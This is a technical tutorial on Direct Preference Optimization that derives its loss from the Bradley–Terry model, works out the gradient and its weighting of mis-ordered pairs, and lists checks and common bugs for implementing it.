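# Training a language model directly on human preferences: the gradient of the preference likelihood and its weighting of mis-ordered pairs

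## Preference data and how its likelihood is written in terms of the policy

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on records of which of two responses to a prompt people preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* to replace a longer procedure, which first trains a separate model to score responses and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high scores. DPO instead treats the language model itself as a statistical model of human choices and fits it to the records by maximum likelihood, the standard method for such models. Developers adopted it quickly. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names Zephyr-β, from October 2023, as the model that started the trend, and lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among later models trained with DPO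 or a variant of it.

DPO gives more weight to the gradient from a pair of responses when the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. The meaning of "wrong order" depends on how DPO turns a language model into a model of choices.

### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text in tokens, pieces of about a word or less, and at each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. This makes the model a probability distribution over all possible responses, and in that role it goes by the name of policy, a word from reinforcement learning. The notation is π_θ(y|x), where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Logarithms turn the product into a sum over the T tokens of the response:

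log π_θ(y|x) = log π_θ(y_1|x) + log π_θ(y_2|x, y_1) + … + log π_θ(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. All logarithms here are natural, so the unit is the nat. Real responses are much longer, and a response of 200 tokens that each have probability 0.5 has a log-probability of −139 nats. Even a very good response has a tiny probability as an exact string, so the useful quantities in practice are changes in log-probabilities and differences between them.

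Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts θ to raise this sum, log π_θ(y|x), for good responses supplied as targets. Preference training usually starts from the resulting model. Trainers also keep a frozen copy of that model as the reference policy π_ref and measure how far the policy has moved from it.

SFT requires somebody to produce a good response. Rafailov and colleagues remark that judging between two finished responses is often easier, which is why people collect preferences. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (w for "winning") and a rejected response y_l (l for "losing"). In the original recipe, the SFT model generates both responses and a human labeller picks one. Lambert reports that in most of the popular datasets, a strong language model now picks instead. In both cases, the pair records which response won but not how clear the win was.

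### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit anything to such records one needs a formula for the probability that a given response wins. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a number, its strength, and makes the probability that one item beats another depend only on the difference between their strengths, through the logistic function

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This function climbs from 0 to 1 as z increases. It equals 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.73 at z = 1 and about 0.95 at z = 3. It also satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so the chances of the two items always add up to one. For responses to a prompt, the strength goes by the name of reward, r(x,y), and the model reads

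P(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = σ( r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2) )

Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley–Terry model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive it. One of the simplest assumes that odds multiply, so if people favour B over A at 2 to 1, and A over C at 3 to 1, they must favour B over C at 6 to 1. Any model with this property has the Bradley–Terry form. The rival Thurstone–Mosteller model replaces σ with the normal cumulative distribution function, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits. The choice of σ is therefore partly a matter of convenience, but it determines the exact shape of DPO's weight.

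Maximum likelihood means choosing the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) works through a taste test of four variants of one product, with 372 comparisons in all. Tasters chose variant 1 in 28 of its 140 comparisons with variant 2. The fitted "worths" of variants 1 to 4 are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, where a variant's worth is the exponential of its strength, scaled so that the four sum to one. The fitted chance that variant 1 beats variant 2 is therefore 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.519) = 0.172, or about 24 wins in 140 against the 28 observed. Tasters never compared variants 3 and 4 directly, but the fit predicts that variant 3 would win about 62% of the time.

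A taste test with four items and hundreds of comparisons provides enough data to estimate a separate strength for each item. A language model has a vast number of possible responses, most of which appear in at most one comparison, so a table of separate strengths would be useless. Instead, a function has to compute the strength of a response from its text.

In the older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that function is a separate reward model. Trainers usually start from the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number r_φ(x,y), and fit it by minimising −log σ( r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l) ) over the preference pairs. They then have the policy generate responses, score these with the reward model, and use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), to make high-scoring responses more probable. To keep the policy close to π_ref,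 they also penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers. The procedure works but is laborious, because trainers must sample from the policy throughout training and PPO needs another network to estimate the value of partial responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists this overhead among the reasons for seeking alternatives.

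### From a reward to a policy and back

DPO starts from the same objective as the reinforcement-learning stage. For a prompt x and any reward function r, find the policy π that maximises

E_π[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π denotes the average over responses drawn from π. The positive constant β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. The KL divergence is itself an average over responses drawn from π, so the two terms merge into the average of r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

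E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move into the denominator, which leaves the average of

log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) )

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is positive, but it does not in general sum to one over the responses. The remedy is to divide it by its own sum, the normaliser (or partition function)

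Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β )

and to subtract log Z(x) to compensate. With the new distribution

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The term log Z(x) is the same whatever π is. A KL divergence can be no smaller than zero, and by Gibbs' inequality it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the optimum is π = π_r.

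The best policy under the KL penalty is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. If one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by e^(1/β). A smaller β penalizes departures from the reference less, so this factor rises from 2.7 at β = 1 to about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Earlier work had already derived this formula, and it had a serious practical defect. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 responses of length 100 alone. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

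r(x,y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The intractable term is still there, but it depends on the prompt only. The Bradley–Terry model uses nothing except the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference β log Z(x) appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log( π_r(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_r(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

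Everything on the right is computable from two policies and two responses.

### The cancellation on one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and let β = 0.5. The reference probabilities and rewards are given, and the remaining columns follow from the formulas above.

| Response | π_ref | r | π_ref · exp(r/β) | π_r | β log(π_r/π_ref) | r minus previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
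| A | 0.50 | 1.0 | 3.695 | 0.372 | −0.147 | 1.147 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.5 | 6.026 | 0.607 | 0.353 | 1.147 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.0 | 0.200 | 0.020 | −1.147 | 1.147 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 9.920, so the constant in the last column is β log Z = 0.5 × 2.295 = 1.147. The true rewards of B and A differ by 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, and their scaled log-ratios differ by the same amount, 0.353 − (−0.147) = 0.5. Either difference gives B a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.622 of being preferred to A, and calculating it from the log-ratios requires neither Z nor response C.

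Adding 10 to all three rewards multiplies Z by e^20 and raises β log Z by exactly 10, but changes neither the optimal policy nor any choice probability. Comparisons between responses to one prompt can therefore reveal only differences in reward on that prompt, not its level. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in general. They also prove that each family of rewards that differ by such a shift contains exactly one member that equals β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, with no Z term. In the example, that member is the sixth column. A has a negative value there, despite its true reward of 1.0, because its probability is lower under the optimal policy than under the reference.

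### The DPO loss

Up to this point π_r has been the optimal policy for a true reward that nobody knows. The last step puts the policy under training, π_θ, in its place, and looks for the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable. Define the implicit reward of a response as

r̂_θ(x,y) = β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that y_w beats y_l is then σ( r̂_θ(x,y_w) − r̂_θ(x,y_l) ). The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss for one pair,

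−log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

and the DPO loss is its average over the dataset.

π_θ can replace π_r because even a half-trained policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, though not for the true reward. Multiplying π_ref(y|x) by exp( r̂_θ(x,y)/β ) gives π_θ(y|x), which already sums to one, so Z = 1 and the closed form returns π_θ unchanged. Every policy reached during training is therefore the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem for some reward, and lowering the loss means searching among those rewards for one that explains the choices. The subtitle of the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this. Lambert thinks readers often miss it because they see only a policy being trained.

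The log-ratio gap g is the change in log-probability since the reference for y_w, minus the same change for y_l. The implicit reward margin is m = βg, and the loss for one pair is −log σ(m). Suppose the reference policy gave y_w a log-probability of −50 and y_l one of −60, and the current policy gives them −48 and −61. The preferred response has gained 2 nats and the rejected one has lost 1, so g = 3. With β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments, m = 0.3, the modelled probability of the human choice is 0.574, and the loss is 0.554. For a given β, these figures depend only on how much each response's log-probability has changed, not on its starting value. For the purposes of DPO's weight, a pair is mis-ordered when m is negative, meaning that the policy has moved towards the rejected response relative to the preferred one, regardless of which response is more probable under the policy.

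### What the loss fits

The preference likelihood is the probability the model assigns to a person's choice between two given responses to a prompt. Training adjusts this probability towards the observed choices. Suppose 1,000 people compare B with A in the example above and 622 pick B. Let m be the margin, B's implicit reward minus A's. The average loss over these 1,000 records is 0.693 at m = 0 and falls to 0.663 at m = 0.5, where σ(m) matches the observed share. It rises to 0.883 at m = 2, where the model gives B far too high a probability. The 378 choices of A limit the margin because their loss increases with m.

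Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show more generally, in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, that with plenty of data, minimising the DPO loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the true and modelled choice probabilities, summed over all pairs of responses and weighted by how often each pair was compared. In most real datasets each pair is compared only once, so there are no dissenting choices to keep its modelled probability away from 0 or 1, and any restraint has to come from elsewhere.

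The DPO likelihood models which response was preferred, taking both responses as given, whereas SFT fits the probability of the text itself by raising the probability of the target responses. In the three-response example, the optimal policy in the table gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.372, 0.607 and 0.020. A second policy that halves the probabilities of A and B and gives the remainder to C has probabilities of 0.186, 0.304 and 0.510. The ratio of B to A is the same in both, so if the dataset compares only A and B, the two policies have identical DPO losses, even though the first answers with C about 2% of the time and the second about half the time. The KL-penalised objective would distinguish them because it averages over everything the policy might generate. The DPO loss contains the reference policy but evaluates it only at responses in the dataset, and it agrees with the KL-penalised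 objective only to the extent that the data determine the reward.

### What the derivation assumes

The argument assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has one reward and the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C. Cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, do not fit this model. Bradley, who had long experience with food tests, found that the model usually fitted well, and that when it did not, one of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked. A refusal among ordinary answers could plausibly be such an item.

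Disagreement between people is probably the more common problem. Bradley describes a small experiment in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. In ten comparisons involving the first diet, one judge preferred it once and the other seven times. The model fitted to their pooled data ranked that diet last, which matched the first judge's taste but was the reverse of the second's. Bradley's test traced the differences between diets mainly to the disagreement between judges. Preference data from thousands of labellers is usually pooled in the same way. The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into a likelihood but does not settle how to combine the preferences of people who want different things, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists among the questions that the derivation leaves open.

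The reference policy must also give every response a positive probability. If π_ref(y|x) is zero, the log-ratio is undefined, and the closed form keeps the response's probability at zero however high its reward. Language models meet this condition in principle because their output layer gives every token a positive probability, but a response from another source can still have a vanishingly small probability. When Rafailov and colleagues had preference data but not the SFT model that generated it, they first fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses and used that as the reference to reduce the mismatch.

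The derivation also lets π range over all probability distributions, as though every response to every prompt had its own adjustable entry in a table. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are responses, and changing one probability changes others. Gopalan and colleagues point out that if no setting of θ reproduces the true reward differences, DPO returns a compromise that depends on which pairs the dataset contains and can even reverse the order of two responses.

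Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the substitution step also tacitly assumes that the optimal policy gives y_w a higher probability than y_l. The algebra does not seem to need this assumption. If the rewards and β stay as in the example but the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the optimal policy gives them 0.658, 0.298 and 0.044, so it favours A even though people tend to prefer B. The implicit rewards of B and A are 0.546 and 0.046, which differ by 0.5 as they should, and the modelled probability of choosing B over A is still 0.622. The objection is right, however, that a policy can reproduce human choices perfectly and still be more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. This happens whenever the reference favours the rejected response by more than (r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β nats. In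 this example the threshold is 1 nat, and the reference favours A by log 6, or 1.79 nats.

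## Deriving the gradient and checking it

Training lowers the loss by changing the parameters θ in small steps against the gradient, the vector of the loss's derivatives with respect to every parameter. For one preference pair, the gradient of the DPO loss L is

∇_θ L = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇_θ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

where m is the implicit reward margin and σ(−m) is the pair weight.

### The chain rule, line by line

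The loss L = −log σ(m) depends on θ only through the margin m, so its gradient is dL/dm, a single number, times ∇_θ m, a vector with one entry per parameter.

To find dL/dm, start with the slope of the logistic function. Differentiating σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) gives

σ′(z) = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))² = σ(z) · (1 − σ(z))

because e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z)) equals 1 − σ(z). The derivative of log σ(m) is σ′(m)/σ(m), so a factor of σ(m) cancels:

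dL/dm = −σ′(m)/σ(m) = −(1 − σ(m)) = −σ(−m)

Written out in full, the margin is

m = β [ log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) + log π_ref(y_l|x) ]

The two reference terms do not depend on θ, so their derivatives are zero and

∇_θ m = β [ ∇_θ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

Multiplying the two results gives the formula at the top. Lambert derives it the same way in *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies his textbook. Rafailov and colleagues write the weight in their main text as σ( r̂_θ(x,y_l) − r̂_θ(x,y_w) ), which is σ(−m) with m written out.

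The bracket points in the direction in parameter space that most steeply raises the log-probability of y_w relative to that of y_l. The pair weight σ(−m) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how far the policy has already moved on this pair. The constant β is the same for all pairs. A plain gradient step with learning rate η adds ηβσ(−m) times the bracket to θ.

β appears a second time inside the weight, since m = βg. Of the two, the outer β matters less than the formula suggests. Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a constant factor in front of the gradient mostly cancels. The β inside the weight does not cancel.

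The reference policy has no gradient of its own because training never changes its parameters. It still affects the update through m. For a single pair it changes only the size of the step, but over a batch it also changes the direction, because it changes each pair's weight in the sum. Trainers can compute the reference log-probabilities once before training and store them.

### Token terms

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and so is its gradient. The bracket expands to

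Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(y_w,t | x, y_w,<t) − Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(y_l,t | x, y_l,<t)

where y_w,t is token t of the preferred response and y_w,<t stands for the tokens before it. Every token of y_w has the same coefficient, +βσ(−m), in the update, and every token of y_l has −βσ(−m). The loss contains no information about which tokens made one response better than the other.

If both responses begin with the same tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel. Suppose the preferred response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and the rejected one is "The capital of Australia is Sydney." Every token up to and including "is" has the same context in both responses, so its terms subtract to exactly zero. The first remaining terms raise the probability of "Canberra" and lower that of "Sydney". The terms for the final full stops do not cancel exactly, because one full stop follows "Canberra" and the other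 follows "Sydney".

### Three pairs worked through

The table applies the formulas to three pairs at β = 0.1. Each cell with two numbers gives y_w first and then y_l.

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probabilities | −40, −45 | not needed | −60, −40 |
| Policy log-probabilities | −42, −55 | not needed | −55, −43 |
| Log-ratios | −2, −10 | −3, +5 | +5, −3 |
| Log-ratio gap g | 8 | −8 | 8 |
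| Margin m | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pair weight σ(−m) | 0.310 | 0.690 | 0.310 |
| β × pair weight | 0.031 | 0.069 | 0.031 |
| Loss | 0.371 | 1.171 | 0.371 |

In pair A, the policy has lowered the log-probability of both responses, but it has lowered that of the rejected one by 8 nats more, so the margin is positive. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the preferred response had risen by 8 nats and that of the rejected one had not changed. Pair B is mis-ordered, and its weight is 2.2 times that of pair A.

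Pair C has the same weight as pair A, although the policy still favours the rejected response by 12 nats, which makes that response about 163,000 times more likely than the preferred one. The reference favoured it by 20 nats, and training has removed 8 of them. The policy therefore ranks pair C wrongly, but the pair is not mis-ordered. Swapping its labels gives an instance of pair B, with reference log-probabilities of −40 and −60 and policy log-probabilities of −43 and −55. The policy then favours the preferred response by 12 nats, but the weight is 0.69. Rafailov and colleagues annotate the weight in their formula "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong". This estimate is the implicit reward, which can be wrong even when the policy ranks the pair correctly.

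### A slip in the original paper

The derivation in appendix A.4 of the DPO paper has a different weight. Rafailov and colleagues swap y_w and y_l in equation 21, so they differentiate −log σ(−m), the loss for a person who preferred y_l. Their last line has the weight σ(m) instead of σ(−m), but they state that it gives the formula in the main text. The two weights are equal only at m = 0. With the appendix's weight, pair A would count 0.69 and pair B 0.31, so the pair already in the right order would get the larger weight.

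The appendix's last line does not follow from equation 21 either. If u is the argument of σ in that equation, then u = −m. The weight is σ(−u) = σ(m), as printed, but the gradient of u is β[∇_θ log π_θ(y_l|x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y_w|x)], so the responses should be exchanged in the bracket too. The formula would then be the correct gradient of a loss that trains the policy towards rejected responses. The printed line exchanges the responses in the weight but not in the bracket, which makes it the gradient of −log(1 + e^m). This function has no lower bound, so gradient descent on it would keep increasing each margin, with a stronger push the larger the margin already was.

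A small calculation confirms the main text. The loss of pair A is 0.37110 at m = 0.8 and 0.37079 at m = 0.801, so its slope is −0.31. This equals −σ(−0.8), whereas −σ(0.8) is −0.69. The loss also flattens out towards zero as m grows, so its slope must approach zero, and of the two expressions only −σ(−m) does so. The slip is unlikely to have affected the experiments, because the code in the paper's appendix B computes only the loss, with the responses in the right order, and leaves the differentiation to software.

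### The weight as a residual

Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, computes the probability of a "yes" as p = σ(v·z), where z is a vector of features and v is a vector of coefficients. If the outcome t is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood with respect to v is −(t − p)z. The term t − p is the residual, the part of the outcome that the model did not predict.

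In DPO the outcome is "the person chose y_w", which is always 1 because y_w denotes the response the person preferred. The model's fitted probability for that choice is σ(m), so the residual is 1 − σ(m) = σ(−m), which is the pair's weight. For pair A, the model gives that choice a probability of 69%, so the weight is 31%.

When people disagree about the same two responses, their residuals balance at the best fit. In the earlier example, 622 of the 1,000 people who compared B with A picked B. At a margin of 0.5 in favour of B, each of those 622 records has weight 0.378 and pushes the margin up, while each of the 378 opposite records has weight 0.622 and pushes it down. The total weight is about 235 in each direction.

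The larger weight on mis-ordered pairs depends on taking logarithms before averaging. Lambert's *Q&A 2*, a set of corrections to his course, amends an earlier derivation that went from maximising the probability of one choice to minimising −log σ. That step is valid for a single pair but not for an average over a dataset. Maximum likelihood averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Maximising the average probability would instead weight each pair by σ(m)σ(−m). This weight is 0.214 for both pair A and pair B, and 0.018 for a badly mis-ordered pair with m = −4, to which DPO gives a weight of 0.982.

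The features that multiply the residual are β times the bracket. In ordinary logistic regression the features are fixed, but here they change whenever θ does. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, analyse a simplified DPO in which they stay fixed. They describe each response by φ(x,y), the gradient of its log-probability at the start of training, and let the policy be proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(v·φ(x,y)), with v as the only trainable part. If δ is the difference φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l), the margin is βv·δ, and each training step moves v along the average of

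β · σ(−β v·δ) · δ

This is exactly logistic regression on the feature differences δ, with every outcome equal to 1. The approximation holds for a real network only near the starting point.

Training starts at v = 0, where every pair has weight 1/2, so the first step follows the plain average of the differences δ, and each pair's influence depends only on its δ. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a programming task whose solution is max(xs), the largest number in a list. The rejected answer min(xs) uses the wrong operation. The rejected answer max(0, max(xs)) uses the right one but adds a faulty lower bound of zero, so the part it shares with the solution largely cancels out of δ.

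Their experiments suggest that the content of the rejected responses matters. They trained a 14-billion-parameter student model on correct solutions from a stronger model, paired with incorrect ones. Averaged over four attempts per problem, the trained student solved 59.7% of held-out problems when the incorrect solutions came from the student's original model, and 63.3% when they came from a Llama model of about one billion parameters. The preferred responses and training settings were the same in both runs, but the weights could differ after the first step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bracket.

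### RankNet

The same gradient was in use in web search long before DPO. A search engine has to order documents by their relevance to a query, and it can learn a scoring function from pairs in which one document is more relevant than the other. RankNet, a method from 2005, does this by maximum likelihood. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, gives a full account of it. If a network with parameters w gives document i the score s_i and document j the score s_j, RankNet sets the probability that i should rank above j to 1 / (1 + e^(−c(s_i − s_j))), where c is a positive constant. When i is in fact the more relevant document, the loss is log(1 + e^(−c(s_i − s_j))), and its gradient is

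−c · 1 / (1 + e^(c(s_i − s_j))) · ( ∂s_i/∂w − ∂s_j/∂w )

If c = β and the score s of a response y is its log-ratio, log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), then c(s_i − s_j) is the margin m, 1/(1 + e^m) equals σ(−m), and the expression matches the DPO gradient term by term.

Several of Burges's observations apply to DPO unchanged. Two items with equal scores have a loss of log 2, not zero, so training still pushes them apart. For a badly mis-ordered pair, the loss becomes linear in the margin, so the push levels off at a maximum. The method accepts inconsistent judgments, even cyclic preferences. It also accepts a target probability between 0 and 1, such as the share of judges who preferred item i, in which case the residual is the target minus the fitted probability.

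Burges describes each pair as exerting equal and opposite forces on its two documents. A document in several pairs receives the sum of its forces, so RankNet can add them up first and then do the slow differentiation step once per document instead of once per pair. This cut its training time from nearly quadratic to nearly linear in the number of documents per query. DPO can save computation in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt in one of their experiments and formed all six possible pairs. Their loss function takes a list of log-probabilities and a list of pairs of indices into it, so a response can appear in several pairs without a separate pass through the network for each.

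The logistic loss had alternatives even in web search. The *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* lists it next to the RankSVM loss, max(0, 1 − t), where t is the difference between the two scores. The gradient of the RankSVM loss with respect to t has the same size for every pair with t below 1 and is zero once t exceeds 1.

Unlike DPO's scores, RankNet's are unconstrained and used only to sort documents, so raising both scores in a pair by 5 doesn't change the documents' order. In DPO, the same change would keep the margin the same but lower the probability of other responses, changing what the policy generates.

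### Rankings of several responses

If people rank K responses instead of comparing two, the Plackett–Luce model replaces Bradley–Terry. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response among all K, then of the best among those that remain. At each stage, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the implicit reward as before, and the normaliser Z(x) cancels again. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, derive the gradient. For each choice, the weight is one minus the fitted probability of the chosen response among those available. The bracket subtracts an average of the other responses' gradients, weighted by the exponentials of their implicit rewards. If the chosen response has an implicit reward of 0 and the two others have 0.8 and −0.4, the fitted probability of the choice is 1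 / (1 + 2.226 + 0.670) = 0.257. The weight is then 0.743, and the two unchosen responses take 77% and 23% of the downward push. With a single unchosen response, the formula reduces to DPO's. Tang and Feng compared the two methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a language model as the judge. Training on the best response out of a set raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 40.2% with DPO to 48.1%, but the win rate adjusted for response length only rose from 41.2% to 41.3%. Much of the gain may therefore reflect longer answers.

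### Checks on an implementation

The loss takes about four lines of code, but several mistakes in it cause no errors and still let the loss fall as expected. A few checks with known answers will find most of them.

Before the first update, the policy equals the reference, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair must have a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and a weight of 1/2. If the values scatter around these numbers, a likely cause is that dropout, which randomly switches off network units during training, is active in the policy but not in the reference. A larger discrepancy suggests that the two models come from different checkpoints, or that the stored reference log-probabilities were computed on differently tokenised text.

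This test cannot detect a sign error, because at m = 0 the correct weight σ(−m) and the appendix's σ(m) are both 1/2, and swapping the labels leaves the loss unchanged. Testing the sign requires nonzero margins, which pairs A, B and C have. A loss function that takes log-probabilities as inputs should return 0.371 for pairs A and C. It should return 1.171 for pair B, using the reference and policy values obtained by swapping the labels in pair C.

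The weight and the loss of a pair also check each other. Since the loss is −log σ(m), exp(−loss) is σ(m), and therefore

pair weight = 1 − exp(−loss)

For pair A this gives 1 − 0.690 = 0.310. The test is informative only if the weight is calculated separately, for instance from the logged implicit rewards as σ( r̂_θ(x,y_l) − r̂_θ(x,y_w) ). The formula holds for each pair but not for batch averages. Pairs A and B have an average loss of 0.771, from which the formula would give a weight of 0.537, but their average weight is 0.5.

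A finite-difference test compares the gradient the software computes with the measured effect of a small change. The quick version changes a log-probability directly. If the policy's log-probability for y_w in pair A rises from −42.01 to −41.99, the loss falls from 0.37141 to 0.37079, and dividing the change in loss by 0.02 gives −0.031. The software's derivative should match this value, which equals −βσ(−m), for y_w and should be +0.031 for y_l.

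The full version covers the network as well. Choose a random direction d in parameter space and a small number ε, and compare

[ L(θ + εd) − L(θ − εd) ] / (2ε)

with the product d·∇_θ L. A small model in double precision with dropout switched off gives clean numbers, and the policy should first have moved some way from the reference. Agreement shows that the software differentiates the loss correctly. It cannot show that the loss is the right one, because both sides of the comparison use the same loss.

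One can also take a single plain gradient step on one pair. Burges shows that, to first order, a step with learning rate η changes the loss by −η times the squared length of the gradient. If η is small enough, the pair's loss must fall and its margin must rise. The log-probability of the preferred response need not rise, because the step acts on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities.

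### Usual coding errors

The code should sum log-probabilities over response tokens only, masking the prompt and the padding that brings shorter sequences up to a common length. If the prompt is left unmasked, its log-probability appears in both sums and cancels from the margin and the bracket, because both responses follow the same prompt. It still corrupts the logged log-probabilities and implicit rewards, and it no longer cancels if the code truncates the two sequences differently or averages over tokens. Unmasked padding generally does not cancel, because the shorter response has more of it.

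Averaging over tokens instead of summing is a more serious error. If both responses in pair A have 100 tokens, the log-ratio gap shrinks from 8 to 0.08 and the weight moves from 0.310 to 0.498, so the weight hardly responds to training. Unequal lengths can even reverse the order. With 20 tokens in y_w and 200 in y_l, the log-ratios of −2 and −10 become −0.10 and −0.05, and the pair looks mis-ordered. Some methods deliberately normalise by length, but they choose their other constants accordingly.

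Swapped labels are harder to notice because the training loss falls normally while the policy learns to write rejected responses. Accuracy on held-out pairs also rises if the same code prepared them. The error can be found by printing a few pairs exactly as the loss function receives them and reading them.

Errors with the reference policy take several forms:

- If the reference is a separate copy but the optimiser also updates it, descent moves it towards the rejected responses while the policy moves towards the preferred ones. The margin initially grows about twice as fast as it should, so the loss curve looks better than that of a correct run. Comparing the reference's parameters before and after a step exposes the problem.
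- If the reference is the same object as the policy, and the code blocks gradients through it, the loss stays at 0.693 for ever. The policy still changes, with a constant weight of 1/2 on every pair.
- If the reference is the same object and gradients do flow through it, the two contributions cancel and nothing changes.

Some programmers write the update themselves, as the pair weight times the log-ratio gap, instead of differentiating −log σ(m). The software must then treat the weight as a constant. If it differentiates the weight too, an extra term reduces the push on pair A from 0.310 to 0.139 and reverses the push on any pair whose margin exceeds about 1.3. Lambert's corrections make the same point about reinforcement learning, where the factor that multiplies the gradient of a log-probability must also be treated as a constant.

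A correct formula can still give wrong results if it is computed at low precision. Between 128 and 256, the 16-bit format bfloat16, common in training, can represent only whole numbers, so it would store a log-probability of −139.4 as −139. The log-ratios in pairs A to C are only a few nats, so rounding errors of up to half a nat in each of four log-probabilities would distort them badly. Summing in 32-bit precision avoids this. Code should also call a built-in log-sigmoid function, as Rafailov and colleagues do, rather than compute σ(m) and then take its logarithm. For a strongly negative margin, σ(m) can round to zero, which makes the logarithm minus infinity.

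## What the pair weight does during training

When training starts from the reference policy, every pair has an initial weight of 1/2. The weight cannot exceed 1, so a mis-ordered pair's weight can at most double, while the weight of a pair that the policy has already separated correctly can fall to a tenth or a thousandth of its initial value. In practice, the weighting therefore mostly reduces the influence of pairs the policy has already learned, and only slightly increases the influence of mis-ordered pairs.

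A small step on one pair raises that pair's own margin, so a pair that starts at zero can become mis-ordered only if updates from other pairs lower its margin.

### The weight in numbers

The table covers the default β of 0.1 and the 0.5 that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarising Reddit posts. The "push" multiplies the bracket in the gradient and equals β times the weight.

| Log-ratio gap g (nats) | Weight at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Push at β = 0.5 |
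|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.881 | 0.088 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| −5 | 0.622 | 0.062 | 0.924 | 0.462 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 4.4 | 0.392 | 0.039 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.269 | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 22 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

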